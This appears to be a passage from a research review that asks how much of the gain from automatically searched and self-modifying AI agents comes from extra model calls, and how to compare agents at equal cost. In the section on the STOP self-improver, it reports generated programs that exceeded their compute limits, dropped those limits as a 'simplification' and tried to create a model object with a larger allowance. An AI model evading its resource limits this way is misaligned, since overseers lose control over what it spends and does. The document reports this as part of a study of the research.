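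The agents found on MGSM also worked on other maths questions. On GSM8K, the best agent scored 69.5%, compared with 34.9% for a single call, 37.8% for a vote among five answers and 43.6% for debate. On GSM-Hard, a version with harder numbers, it scored 31.2%, compared with 18.0% for the best baseline. This transfer shows that the search didn't just fit its validation questions, but the gain could still have come from the extra calls rather than the design, since additional drafts and checks can help on any similar problem.

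Hu and colleagues' baselines are strangely weak. In Huang and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, debate scored 83.0% and a vote of nine scored 88.2%. Both scores are roughly twice those of Hu and colleagues' versions, and well above their searched agent's. Four extra votes could explain a small part of the gap, but hardly 50 points. The two teams may also have used different releases of GPT-3.5, prompts and samples of questions.

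On SVAMP and ASDiv, two sets of shorter word problems, a single call in Hu and colleagues' framework scored 77.8% and 88.9%, and the searched agents added only 1 to 5 points. GPT-3.5 could evidently do arithmetic and return an answer in the required form, but it did badly once a problem needed several steps. This pattern would make sense if the model wrote too little working before answering. The framework required every reply in JSON, a rigid data format with separate fields for the reasoning and the answer, which might have cut the reasoning short. An agent with several calls would then gain partly because each call gave the model more room to work, and a better single prompt might have recovered some of the same accuracy with much less compute. This explanation is only a guess, but it should be tested before anyone credits the full 25 points to the agent's design.

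Three controls would help to explain the results:

- On MGSM, a single call with a prompt that lets the model reason freely, plus a vote over as many of those calls as the searched agent makes.
- On ARC, up to 41 independent drafts, each run on the puzzle's examples, with a vote among those that solve the most.
- On both, versions of the winning agent with one part removed at a time.

The published comparison has none of these. Its voting baseline uses at most five samples, and it doesn't report how many calls the winning agents made on average. El and colleagues later replicated the search and studied its cost.

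### AFlow's ready-made parts

*AFLOW* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), which came out a few months after Meta Agent Search, makes the use of extra calls more explicit. It calls its agents workflows and arranges them in a tree, starting with a single call with a blank prompt. In each of up to 20 rounds, AFlow picks an earlier workflow, usually favouring high scores, and asks a language model to make one change. It then runs the new workflow five times on the validation questions and records whether the change helped. In the main experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed the changes and GPT-4o-mini ran the workflows.

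The search can insert ready-made blocks called operators:

- Review and Revise are a critique and a rewrite, at one call each.
- Ensemble gives the model several answers and asks it to choose one. It costs one call on top of those that wrote the answers.
- Test runs a program on public test cases and asks the model to repair failures, up to three times.
- Programmer has the model write and run code to solve the problem, with up to three tries.

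The instructions to the optimising model also suggest review, revision and ensembles, and say that "complex graphs may yield better results". They limit the workflow's complexity to 10 but do not penalise model calls. Zhang and colleagues define the best workflow as the one with the highest score.

The validation questions may also favour extra attempts. Before the search, AFlow runs the blank workflow five times and keeps questions on which its scores vary a lot, because the model sometimes gets them right and sometimes wrong. This removes many questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, which would gain little from more attempts. Zhang and colleagues do this to save computation, but it probably makes repeated attempts look more useful during the search than they are on the whole benchmark. The final scores don't have this problem because they come from a separate test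 set.

The table compares three of the printed workflows with a vote over five answers. The call counts come from the code.

| Benchmark | What the workflow does | Calls | One call | Vote of five | AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Writes three answers, chooses one, shortens it | 5 | 68.1 | 68.9 | 73.5 |
| MATH | Solves with code and in prose, writes two more solutions, chooses one | 6 to 8 | 48.6 | 50.4 | 56.2 |
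| MBPP | Writes three programs, chooses one, tests and repairs it | 4 to 8 | 71.8 | 73.6 | 83.4 |

These workflows make about as many calls as the vote, or slightly more, and score 5 to 10 points higher, so the number of calls alone doesn't explain their advantage. Each workflow does something that the vote doesn't.

On HotpotQA, which scores answers by how well they match a short reference text, the workflow's last call shortens the answer to a name or phrase. Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to formatting. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, the workflow runs its program on a test case. MBPP has no separate public tests, so Zhang and colleagues used the first test case of each problem. The test result is useful external feedback, and a voting baseline without it is at a disadvantage.

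We can see some of these effects separately in the log of AFlow's search on MATH. The blank workflow scored 48.7% in validation. Adding the Programmer operator and a call to write up the result raised this to 52.4%. AFlow then added an ensemble to that workflow in three separate attempts, which scored 52.8%, 52.4% and 47.2%. Adding an ensemble directly to the blank workflow lowered the score to 43.4%, although Zhang and colleagues attribute part of that drop to a prompt that didn't enforce the right answer format. The largest later gain, to 55.1%, came from giving the ensemble a more detailed solution as one of its options. At least in this search, running code helped more than choosing among several answers.

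There was little left to gain on GSM8K, where a single call and a vote both scored 92.7% and AFlow scored 93.5%. When Zhang and colleagues removed the operators, AFlow still reached 93.1% and wrote its own version of an ensemble, which generated three solutions by different methods and compared them in a fourth call. They regard this as a sign that AFlow can invent such structures. But the standard instructions already describe an ensemble in some detail, so the optimising model had little to invent unless the team changed them for this test.

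An independent team got a similar workflow but a less impressive result. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used AFlow to plan the analysis of satellite images. The search cost about $44 and produced a workflow of six calls that answers the question, refines the answer, verifies it, chooses among the three versions, validates the format and formats the result. The second version builds on the first and the third on the second, so they are likely to share mistakes.

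Li and colleagues tested this workflow on 996 planning tasks with GPT-4o-mini. Its F1 score for choosing the essential tools was 0.44, against 0.42 for a single call, so five extra calls brought almost no gain. It improved more on putting the steps in the right order, scoring 0.68 against 0.55. A debate among three copies of the model, which takes ten calls by their description, scored 0.57 on tools and 0.62 on order. The paper was promoting a different system, which did best overall, so Li and colleagues had no particular reason to tune AFlow.

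Extra calls can also lower scores, and a search can return a large agent that does worse than the model alone. Zhang and colleagues reran Meta Agent Search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the designer and GPT-4o-mini inside the agents. Across six benchmarks, the agents it found averaged 67.2%, compared with 72.8% for a single call. The agent for HotpotQA makes 14 calls and scored 64.5%, compared with 68.1% for one call. Two of its steps use a "Knowledge Retrieval Agent" to look up information, but the code doesn't connect this agent to a database or search engine, so the model can only supply text from memory. Zhang and colleagues developed a competing method, so their rerun may not show Meta Agent Search at its best.

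### AFlow's cost claims

Zhang and colleagues report that AFlow lets smaller models beat GPT-4o on some tasks at 4.55% of the cost. The figure comes from HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and compares two different models. DeepSeek-V2.5 with an AFlow workflow scored 93.9% and cost $0.029 for the whole test set. A single call to GPT-4o for each problem scored the same and cost $0.637.

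But a single call to DeepSeek-V2.5 for each problem cost only $0.013, or 2% of the GPT-4o price, so the saving comes entirely from the cheaper model. Adding the workflow made that model about 2.3 times as expensive to run and raised its score from 88.6% to 93.9%, which may well be worth the extra cost.

Comparisons within one model are more informative, and some of them favour AFlow:

| Model and method on HumanEval | Score | Cost of the test set |
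|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, one call | 87.0% | $0.022 |
| GPT-4o-mini, Self-Refine | 87.8% | $0.123 |
| GPT-4o-mini, vote of five | 91.6% | $0.179 |
| GPT-4o-mini, AFlow | 94.7% | $0.051 |
| GPT-4o, one call | 93.9% | $0.637 |
| GPT-4o, vote of five | 94.7% | $5.035 |
| GPT-4o, AFlow | 96.2% | $1.011 |

With GPT-4o-mini, AFlow cost 2.3 times as much as a single call but less than a third as much as the vote, and it scored higher than both. This is direct evidence that a searched workflow can use computation better than plain voting. However, AFlow solved only about four more of the roughly 131 test problems than the vote did, and its access to public tests may explain some of that advantage. The costs also exclude the search itself.

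Zhang and colleagues' headline result is that AFlow beats hand-made methods by 5.7% on average. This is a relative gain, since AFlow's average score was 80.3 and the vote's was 76.0, a difference of 4.3 points.

Some later searches treat cost as part of the design problem. *Multiagent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (2025) describes a system that chooses a different agent for each question, which lets it vary the number of calls and the amount of text. The paper reports scores 0.54% to 16.89% higher than those of existing multi-agent systems, at 6% to 45% of their run-time cost.

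## How much of a self-modifying coding agent's progress comes from extra attempts?

Extra attempts probably account for less than half of the progress in the best-documented case, the Darwin Gödel Machine, built by Zhang and colleagues (a different team from AFlow's). Its score on a set of real software bugs rose from 20% to 50%. About two-thirds of that gain came before the agent began writing several patches for each bug and choosing among them, and better tools for viewing and editing files probably explain most of that earlier gain. This split is only an estimate, because the team never gave the starting agent the same number of attempts. On a second benchmark, extra attempts could in principle explain the whole gain.

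### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, a design Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2003. As Ren and colleagues describe it, the Gödel machine would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change raised its expected utility. Nobody can prove this for changes to ordinary software, so Zhang and colleagues test each change on a benchmark instead. "Darwin" refers to the archive of earlier versions from which the system picks parents for new ones.

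An agent with benchmark score α and *n* working children has the weight

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n}$$

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the total for the archive. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks but already has four children has a weight of 0.10. A childless agent that solves 40% has a weight of 0.27, and one that solves 20% still has 0.05. The cost of running an agent doesn't enter the formula.

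A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, and the benchmark's hidden tests with their results. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a programming task, which the parent carries out on its own code. The parent never sees the hidden tests, and Zhang and colleagues found no hard-coded answers when they inspected the changes.

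Each new version first tries 10 tasks, which shows whether it still works at all, and then 50 more. If it solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it tries another 140. All 200 tasks come from SWE-bench Verified and involve only three Python projects (Django, Sphinx and Astropy). The search on Polyglot, which has exercises in six programming languages, used 10 tasks and then 50.

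After 80 iterations on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. The run took about two weeks and cost an estimated $22,000. On Polyglot, with the cheaper o3-mini, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The 50.0% on SWE-bench was also measured on tasks used in the search, so it is probably a little inflated.

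### Which changes raised the score

Zhang and colleagues published the six code changes that led from the starting agent to the SWE-bench winner. The starting agent's editing tool could view and overwrite only whole files.

| Step | Change | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | | 20.0% |
| 1 | Tries again, up to three attempts in all, if a patch is empty or only touches test files | Extra attempts, after a failure | |
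| 2 | Views a chosen range of lines | Tool | |
| 3 | Edits by replacing one exact string | Tool | 40.5% |
| 4 | Summarises the conversation when it gets too long for the model | Memory | |
| 5 | Writes three patches, tests them and chooses one | Extra attempts | |
| 6 | Shows each attempt the earlier patches and their test results | Refinement | 50.0% |

The middle score belongs to agent 24 in the archive, whose code change is identical to step 3. So the first three steps added 20.5 points and the last three added 9.5. Neither figure isolates the effect of one kind of change. The retry rule in step 1 may have contributed to the early gain, although it uses extra attempts only when the agent has nothing worth submitting. The summaries in step 4 may have contributed to the later gain. Each score on 200 tasks also has a standard error of about 3.5 points.

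The details of a tool can matter a lot. Agent 6 also received a finer editing tool, but its version kept the old overwrite command and added options for editing by line or by word, and the agent scored 23.3%. The comparison with agent 24 isn't entirely fair, because agent 24 had inherited the retry rule and the line viewer, while agent 6's change started from the original editor. Still, neither agent wrote several patches and chose among them, so this can't explain the 17-point difference.

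The final agent uses much more computation than the first. It always makes three attempts at a bug, while the starting agent makes one. It also asks the model to find the project's existing tests, run them on each usable patch and run them again on the chosen patch. In total, the printed code runs about eight sessions with the model instead of one, plus a call to break any tie. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their better agents cost more to run than the starting agent, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones. They have published the model's output logs, so other researchers could measure the difference.

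The researchers had also left parts for the selection step in the starting program. It already imported functions for scoring a test report and for breaking ties between patches, even though its main routine produced only one patch. In step 5, the search mostly connected these parts, much as AFlow inserts its ready-made operators.

The order was different on Polyglot, where the first printed change lets the agent make up to three attempts, running tests after each one and passing the results to the next attempt. The new editing commands came second, followed by a change to one of them and a more detailed summary of the test results. Zhang and colleagues don't give scores for these steps, so we can't tell from this lineage how much the extra attempts contributed.

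### The missing baseline

Zhang and colleagues did run several controls, all of which change how the search works.

| Search | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent so far as the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

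These results suggest that the archive helps a great deal and that letting evolved agents make the edits also helps. They don't show what the starting agent would score with three attempts and the same tests and tie-breaker, because no baseline had these. The team also compared its winners with hand-built agents. OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same model. That comparison doesn't hold the number of attempts or model calls fixed either.

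The comparison between searches is also uneven, because the full search had a much larger design budget than the two ablations. It cost an estimated $22,000, while the ablations, one without self-editing and one without the archive, cost about $10,000 each. Some of this difference may arise because a search that finds better agents sends more of them to the 200-task stage, and each one may cost more to run.

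Two further tests would help to separate the tools from the attempts:

- Run the starting agent with three attempts and the selection step, but with its original tools.
- Run the final agent with only one patch per bug. The number of patches is already a command-line setting, so this needs no new code.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that 60 SWE-bench tasks cost $350. At that rate, each test on all 200 tasks costs roughly $1,200, or about 5% of the cost of the search. Wang, Zhu and colleagues have since compared newer systems against repeated attempts, including on Terminal-Bench.

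### What transfer can and can't show

The winning agents also improved some results with models and on benchmarks that the search hadn't used. Sakana AI, which ran the project with a university laboratory, presents this in its summary, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, as proof of "general agent design improvements rather than just model-specific tricks".

Transfer is good evidence against overfitting, because an agent that had merely adapted to the quirks of 200 bugs or one model would do badly elsewhere. But a loop that makes three attempts and picks one isn't specific to any model or programming language, so it can raise scores in new settings without any other improvement in the agent. A gain that transfers may therefore come from better design, more computation or both.

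The size of the gain is more informative. If one attempt solves a share *p* of the tasks, the best-of-*k* formula gives a ceiling of 1 − (1 − *p*)³ for three independent attempts with a perfect checker. Real agents should fall well short of this ceiling because some tasks are much harder than others. The table compares the ceiling with the reported scores, in percent.

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Starting agent | Evolved agent | Ceiling for three attempts by the starting agent |
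|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 50.0 | 48.8 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 | 46.9 |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 | 54.3 |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot, o3-mini | 14.2 | 28.9 | 36.8 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, o3-mini | 14.2 | 30.7 | 36.8 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0 | 33.3 | 68.6 |
| Polyglot | Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6 | 36.8 | 73.3 |
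| Polyglot | SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 24.5 | 48.8 |

The result with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the best evidence for a real improvement in design. The evolved agent beat the ceiling by 12.6 points, so three independent tries by the starting agent almost certainly couldn't have matched it. Even if the starting agent's true rate were 24.5%, two standard errors above its measured score, the ceiling would still be only 57.0%. Claude 3.7 also did no better than Claude 3.5 in the starting scaffold, which suggests that the crude editing tool was limiting both models.

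The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. This is a strong transfer result, but the score is below the ceiling, so extra attempts could still be the cause. The same is true of the Polyglot agent's score and of the SWE-bench agent's score with o3-mini.

Other transfers brought much smaller gains. The Polyglot winner raised the two Claude models' Polyglot scores by just over one point each, which could easily be chance. Gains this small hardly support the conclusion Zhang and colleagues draw from them, that the improvements generalise across models. The same agent gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, even though it makes up to three attempts and can edit by string replacement. So extra attempts can transfer, but they don't always raise scores much.

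### Searches that limit or price computation

In an earlier experiment, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) studied a self-improving program with no firm budget. Their paper, *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, describes a short program that prompts GPT-4 for several improved versions of a piece of code and keeps the one that scores best. They then ran this "improver" on its own code and judged each new version by how well it improved solutions to other problems.

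The seed program was already a form of best-of-*k*, and most of the strategies GPT-4 proposed were more elaborate ways to use repeated calls. The most common was beam search, which keeps the best few candidates and tries to improve each one. Others were genetic algorithms, which combine and alter earlier candidates; simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate early on to avoid getting stuck; and bandit methods, which give more samples to the options that look most promising. Another strategy instead split a program into its functions and improved them one at a time.

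Zelikman and colleagues limited the number of model calls, the samples per call and the number of times an improver could score a solution. They also tested a simple baseline that makes all the permitted calls and keeps the best result after each round. On a task of finding a pattern in noisy bit strings, this baseline scored 64.2%, compared with 57.7% for single attempts that didn't crash. A comparable baseline for the Darwin Gödel Machine would help show how much of its gain requires a search.

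For transfer to new problems, however, the only baseline was the seed program. The improved program raised the score from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle, and from 58.7% to 74.2% on max-cut, a problem about dividing a network into two parts. The seed requests one batch of candidates, while at least one of the improved programs searches over many rounds. The gains may therefore come from using more of the allowance as well as from a better strategy.

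When Zelikman and colleagues didn't strictly enforce the limits, most of the generated programs stayed within them at first, but those that exceeded them scored higher, so the improver selected them. Some later versions dropped the limits from their instructions as a "simplification", and at least one proposal tried to create a new model object with a larger allowance.

Another approach is to include computation in the score. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, did this for an agent that edits its own Python code, like the Darwin Gödel Machine, but always gives the job to the best version so far. With accuracy *s* between 0 and 1, cost *c* in dollars and time *t* in seconds, they rank agents by

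$$U=0.5\,s+0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{c}{10}\right)\right)+0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

A run that reaches 300 seconds is stopped and its utility is halved. The initial agent averaged $1.91 and 130 seconds per task. Making three attempts in parallel would lower utility by about 0.10 through cost alone, so accuracy would have to rise by 19 points to break even. Making them one after another would add the same cost and usually hit the time limit too.

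Under this rule, the agent's score on 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to 53%. The average cost per task rose only 15%, to $2.20, and the average time fell to 117 seconds. The final version scored 51% and cost $1.70 per task, less than the starting agent. The main changes to the agent were faster editing tools and a tool for finding where a piece of code is defined. The cost and time figures are averages over four benchmarks, so those for SWE-bench alone may have changed differently. Still, the results show that a self-editing agent can improve a lot without spending much more on each task.

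The rise from 17% to 53% overstates the gain in coding ability. Robeyns and colleagues say that the five-minute limit probably lowered the starting score, and that much of the early improvement came from working faster. An agent with more time might have solved some of the same bugs without any new tools. The scores were also noisy, falling to 27% just before the best result. The team found little improvement on competition maths and science questions, where the model o3-mini already did well by itself. The search cost about $7,000.

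### Does the improvement compound?

Self-improvement compounds if a better agent is also better at making the next agent. Sakana AI treats higher scores on coding tasks as a sign that an agent has become better at this. That inference is fairly reasonable when the gain comes from a better editing tool, because the agent can use the same tool to edit itself with little extra computation. It is weaker when the gain comes from extra attempts. An agent that tries three times may make better changes to its own code, but it uses roughly three times as much computation on each change. Repeating the gain would require even more attempts, and each additional attempt tends to help less.

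The best evidence that self-improvement compounds comes from a control in which the starting agent made every edit. The control reached 39.0% on SWE-bench, while the full version reached 50.0%. The control therefore achieved 19 points of the full version's 30-point gain, and self-improvement may explain the other 11. The full version also produced working agents more often (51.3% of the time, compared with 32.5%).

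But the evolved agents may have done better as editors partly because they had more attempts. The program runs self-edits through the same main routine as bug fixes, so an agent with the retry rule can also retry a failed change to its own code. The starting agent in the control had one attempt. Writing three patches and choosing among them can't explain much of the difference in the winning line, because only the last of the six changes came from an agent that did this. The simpler retry rule, however, was present from the second change onwards.

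That line shows no sign of acceleration either, as the first three changes added twice as many points as the last three. The improvements could still be compounding, because the remaining bugs were probably harder, but the rise from 20% to 50% isn't evidence of that by itself.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, question the assumption that agents with higher benchmark scores make more promising parents. Their system judges an agent by the results of all its descendants, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). This could lower the ranking of agents that score well only because they make more attempts, if their descendants don't improve further. But descendants can inherit a retry loop, so this measure alone doesn't separate better design from extra computation. Wang and colleagues also report that an agent evolved with GPT-5 mini and then run on GPT-5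 matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite. This result is ambiguous in the same way as the other transfer results.

*Hyperagents* (2026) raises a different problem with the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose step for deciding what to improve is fixed and hand-written. The new system lets the agent rewrite that step too. Its gains on Polyglot were comparable to the original system's, so that benchmark shows no clear sign that the extra freedom made self-improvement faster.

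A more direct way to test for compounding would be to give an early agent and a late agent the same code to improve and the same number of model calls, then compare the agents they produce. If the late agent consistently produced better ones, extra calls couldn't explain the difference.

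## How can two agents be compared at equal cost?

Researchers compare two agents at equal cost by choosing a resource, giving both agents the same amount of it and seeing which scores higher. The result can depend on the resource, because an agent that makes few calls may still read a lot of text or take a long time. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compared single agents with teams of agents in this way. The single agent or a plain vote usually did about as well as the team, though a few teams scored clearly higher.

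### What to count

Suppose two agents use the same model and each answer 70% of a set of data questions correctly. The voting agent makes five attempts in parallel and returns the most common answer. The repairing agent writes a program, runs it and fixes it twice after reading the errors. Its three calls happen one after another, and the model rereads everything so far on each call. The model writes 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second and costs $1 per million tokens read and $10 per million written.

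| Resource used per question | Voting agent | Repairing agent | Cheaper agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 5 | 3 | Repairing |
| Tokens written | 5,000 | 2,400 | Repairing |
| Tokens read and written | 15,000 | 32,400 | Voting |
| Money | $0.060 | $0.054 | Repairing |
| Waiting time | 10 s | 24 s | Voting |
| Fresh attempts at the task | 5 | 1 | Repairing |
| Program runs that return errors | 0 | 2 | Voting |

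Either designer could publish a comparison in which their own agent looks cheaper.

The number of calls alone is a poor unit of comparison because one call to a reasoning model can use thousands of tokens that the count doesn't show. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) gives a similar example from industrial maintenance. Single-agent tasks about work orders averaged 13.5 calls, 244,200 tokens sent and 144.5 seconds, while multi-agent tasks averaged 12.5 calls, 62,900 tokens sent and 202.7 seconds. The single-agent tasks sent nearly four times as many tokens with a similar number of calls, but the tasks were different, so these figures can't rank the designs.

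Tokens are a better measure, but agents often read far more than they write. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) found that a customer-service agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Matching total tokens would mostly have penalised a team of agents for rereading the same prompts, so Yang and Shi matched written tokens, including hidden reasoning. This favours the team because its extra reading isn't counted.

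The difference between input and output tokens also matters for debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared a three-round debate among three copies of a model with a vote over nine separate answers. Both methods generate nine answers and about the same amount of text, but the debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long because each copy reprocesses what the others wrote.

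Dollar cost combines input and output tokens in one figure, and it is what a buyer pays. However, prices change, and providers discount repeated text. In one of Yang and Shi's checks, ignoring this discount would have overstated the cost of a Gemini agent by 42%. Kapoor and colleagues advise researchers who compare models to avoid dollar costs, because falling prices make old results hard to compare with new ones. For buyers, they recommend dollar costs along with token counts, so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices.

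Waiting time matters when a person needs the answer quickly, and it depends on how many calls can run at once. *AgentBalance* (2025) reports scores under token limits and, separately, under time limits. Counting attempts is natural for coding tasks, although one attempt can be much longer than another. Counting actions matters most when they have effects outside the program, such as emailing a customer.

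A fair comparison needs to control for external feedback as well as compute. In Simhadri's study, the critique-and-retry loop had access to the answer key, an advantage that extra tokens could not have given to voting.

### The cost-accuracy frontier

Researchers can plot each agent's cost against its accuracy instead of choosing a single budget. An agent is on the cost-accuracy frontier if no other agent is at least as accurate at the same cost or less. A new agent is an advance if no cheaper agent is at least as accurate.

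In Simhadri's GSM8K tests, a single run answered 75.7% of questions correctly with 3,720 tokens per question, one revision step reached 85.9% with 4,752, and three runs plus a call that combined them reached 87.7% with 13,945. These three methods are on the frontier, meaning no other method tested was at least as accurate with fewer tokens. A majority vote over three runs reached only 79.2% with 11,434 tokens, so it was less accurate than the revision step and used more than twice as many tokens. The critique-and-retry loop reached 84.7% with 5,676 tokens, also worse than the revision step on both measures, even though it had access to the answer key.

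The number of tokens needed for each additional correct answer rises quickly along the frontier. Moving from a single run to the revision step took about 10,000 extra tokens per additional correct answer, while moving from the revision step to three combined runs took about 510,000.

### Three claims that need different controls

Papers use a higher score to support three different claims, and each needs its own comparison.

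| Claim | What both sides must share | What to compare against |
|---|---|---|
| This agent scores higher | The model and the tasks | Any other agent, at any cost |
| This design uses computation better | The model, the tasks, the run-time budget and the feedback | Votes, retries and other simple ways to use the budget |
| This search method finds better designs | All of these, plus the design budget, starting parts and validation tasks | Other search methods, each run several times |

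Hu and colleagues' ARC agent, which can make 41 model calls, scored higher than a vote among five answers. The result supports the claim that the agent scores higher, but it doesn't show that the design uses computation better.

A good design also doesn't prove that the search method was good, since a single run may have found it by luck. When designs are ranked by accuracy alone, a better search method may just be quicker to find designs that use a lot of compute.

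### Simple retries against complex coding agents

Kapoor and colleagues conducted the best-known test of whether complex designs use computation better. They reran three published, hand-designed coding agents on HumanEval's 164 programming problems. LDB debugs a program by following it as it runs, Reflexion writes notes on why an attempt failed, and LATS searches a tree of alternative programs.

They compared these agents with three simple baselines:

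- Retry asks the model again, up to five times in all, if its program fails the example tests in the problem description.
- Warming does the same but gradually raises the temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more random.
- Escalation starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

The table gives averages over five runs, using GPT-4 for every agent except escalation, which reaches GPT-4 only as its last resort.

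| Agent | Accuracy | Cost of 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| One call | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LDB cost 2.6 times as much as warming and scored 0.1 points higher, which is well within the variation between runs. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored lower. Reflexion and LATS both did worse than a single call. They write some of their own tests, so a faulty test may have led them to reject a correct program, but the experiment included no check for this.

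Retry could make up to five attempts per problem, but it cost only 30% more than one call per problem because it stopped as soon as a program passed the example tests. Stopping early saves many calls on HumanEval, where most first attempts pass. On harder tasks, more problems would use all five attempts.

A buyer can also split the problems between two agents. Sending a random 76% to warming and the rest to escalation would cost about $1.93, the same as calling GPT-4 once per problem, and should score about 91.2% instead of 89.6%. Kapoor and colleagues include such mixtures when they draw the frontier, so the one-call agent falls below it.

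These models are long out of date, and HumanEval problems are much easier than repairing real software. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether planning, reflection and debugging would be worth their cost on harder tasks such as SWE-bench.

### Teams of agents at equal budgets

More recent studies compare single agents with multi-agent systems, in which several model calls play different roles and exchange messages. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six systems that design or choose such teams automatically. They used four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared each system with a vote over five answers from the same model. The vote was usually at least as accurate and often much cheaper, although they recorded the dollar costs afterwards and didn't set equal budgets in advance.

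The main exception was a set of very hard maths questions from Humanity's Last Exam. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a system that picks a different design for each question scored 34.5% for $249, while voting scored 26.2% for $244. Voting barely improved on a single answer (25.6%), so a few more votes probably wouldn't have closed the gap. But this was one run on 168 questions, so luck could account for much of the difference.

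A hand-built team of agents beat the vote far more clearly, though not with every model. Jwalapuram and colleagues wrote a financial task in which the agent must find share prices in long tables, calculate several investors' profits and decide who reached a target first. In their team, one agent interprets the question, another finds the prices and a third does the calculations. An ordinary program runs these steps and compares the investors. With GPT-5, the team scored 96.5% for $555, while the vote scored 57.0% for $478. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the team scored 36.1% for $5.19 and the vote 26.1% for $14.60. With GPT-4o, the team scored about the same as the vote and cost more.

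The GPT-5 result is strong evidence that a design can use computation better, since 16% more voting would hardly add 39 points. It is weaker evidence that teams themselves help, because the researchers built the task to suit a team and their program did the final comparison, which the voting baseline had to do in text. A single agent with the same program might have gained much of the benefit.

For debate, the results are closer. Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 small open models on arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU and common-sense questions. On average, one answer scored 80.4%, the debate 84.4% and the vote of nine 84.8%. Nearly all the benefit from debate came the first time the copies read one another's answers. Debates between different models scored about one point lower than a vote among the same models. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found a slight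 average advantage for debate under a shared limit, with many wins and losses cancelling out. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), copies of Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7% on hard MMLU questions when they corrected their own answers without seeing the others', and 60.7% when they debated.

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, found a more favourable result for teams. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and estimated computing time from both arithmetic operations and memory transfers. A single answer scored 64.3%. With up to about 20 times the computing time, voting reached 68.7%, debate 70.0% and a mixture of agents 71.4%. In a mixture of agents, several copies of the model answer separately, further layers of copies read those answers and write new ones, and a final call combines them. Voting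 stopped improving at around ten answers, while the mixture kept improving up to the largest size tested.

The mixture's lead of 2.7 points is promising but uncertain, because each score on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Each method's score is also its best across several settings tried on the same questions. The team methods had two settings to vary (the number of copies and the number of rounds or layers), while voting had only one.

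*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a single agent with five team designs on questions that require several linked facts. Both are given the same limits on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. Averaged over four models and two benchmarks, the single agent scored 41.8% with a limit of 1,000 tokens, while the best team design scored 38.8%. With a limit of 10,000 tokens, the scores were nearly equal, at 42.6% for the single agent and 42.3% for the best team design.

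With a limit of only 100 tokens, debate scored 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%. That limit may not have worked as intended. On one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 65.4% as a team of agents working in sequence but no more than 45.1% as a single agent. Tran and Kiela found that Gemini teams showed more reasoning text than single agents under the same requested limit, so some of the teams' advantage may come from extra computation.

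They also give a theoretical reason to expect single agents to do well. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* the full context and *M* the messages that one agent writes from that context for another. The messages can't contain more information about the answer than the context does:

$$I(Y;C)\ge I(Y;M)$$

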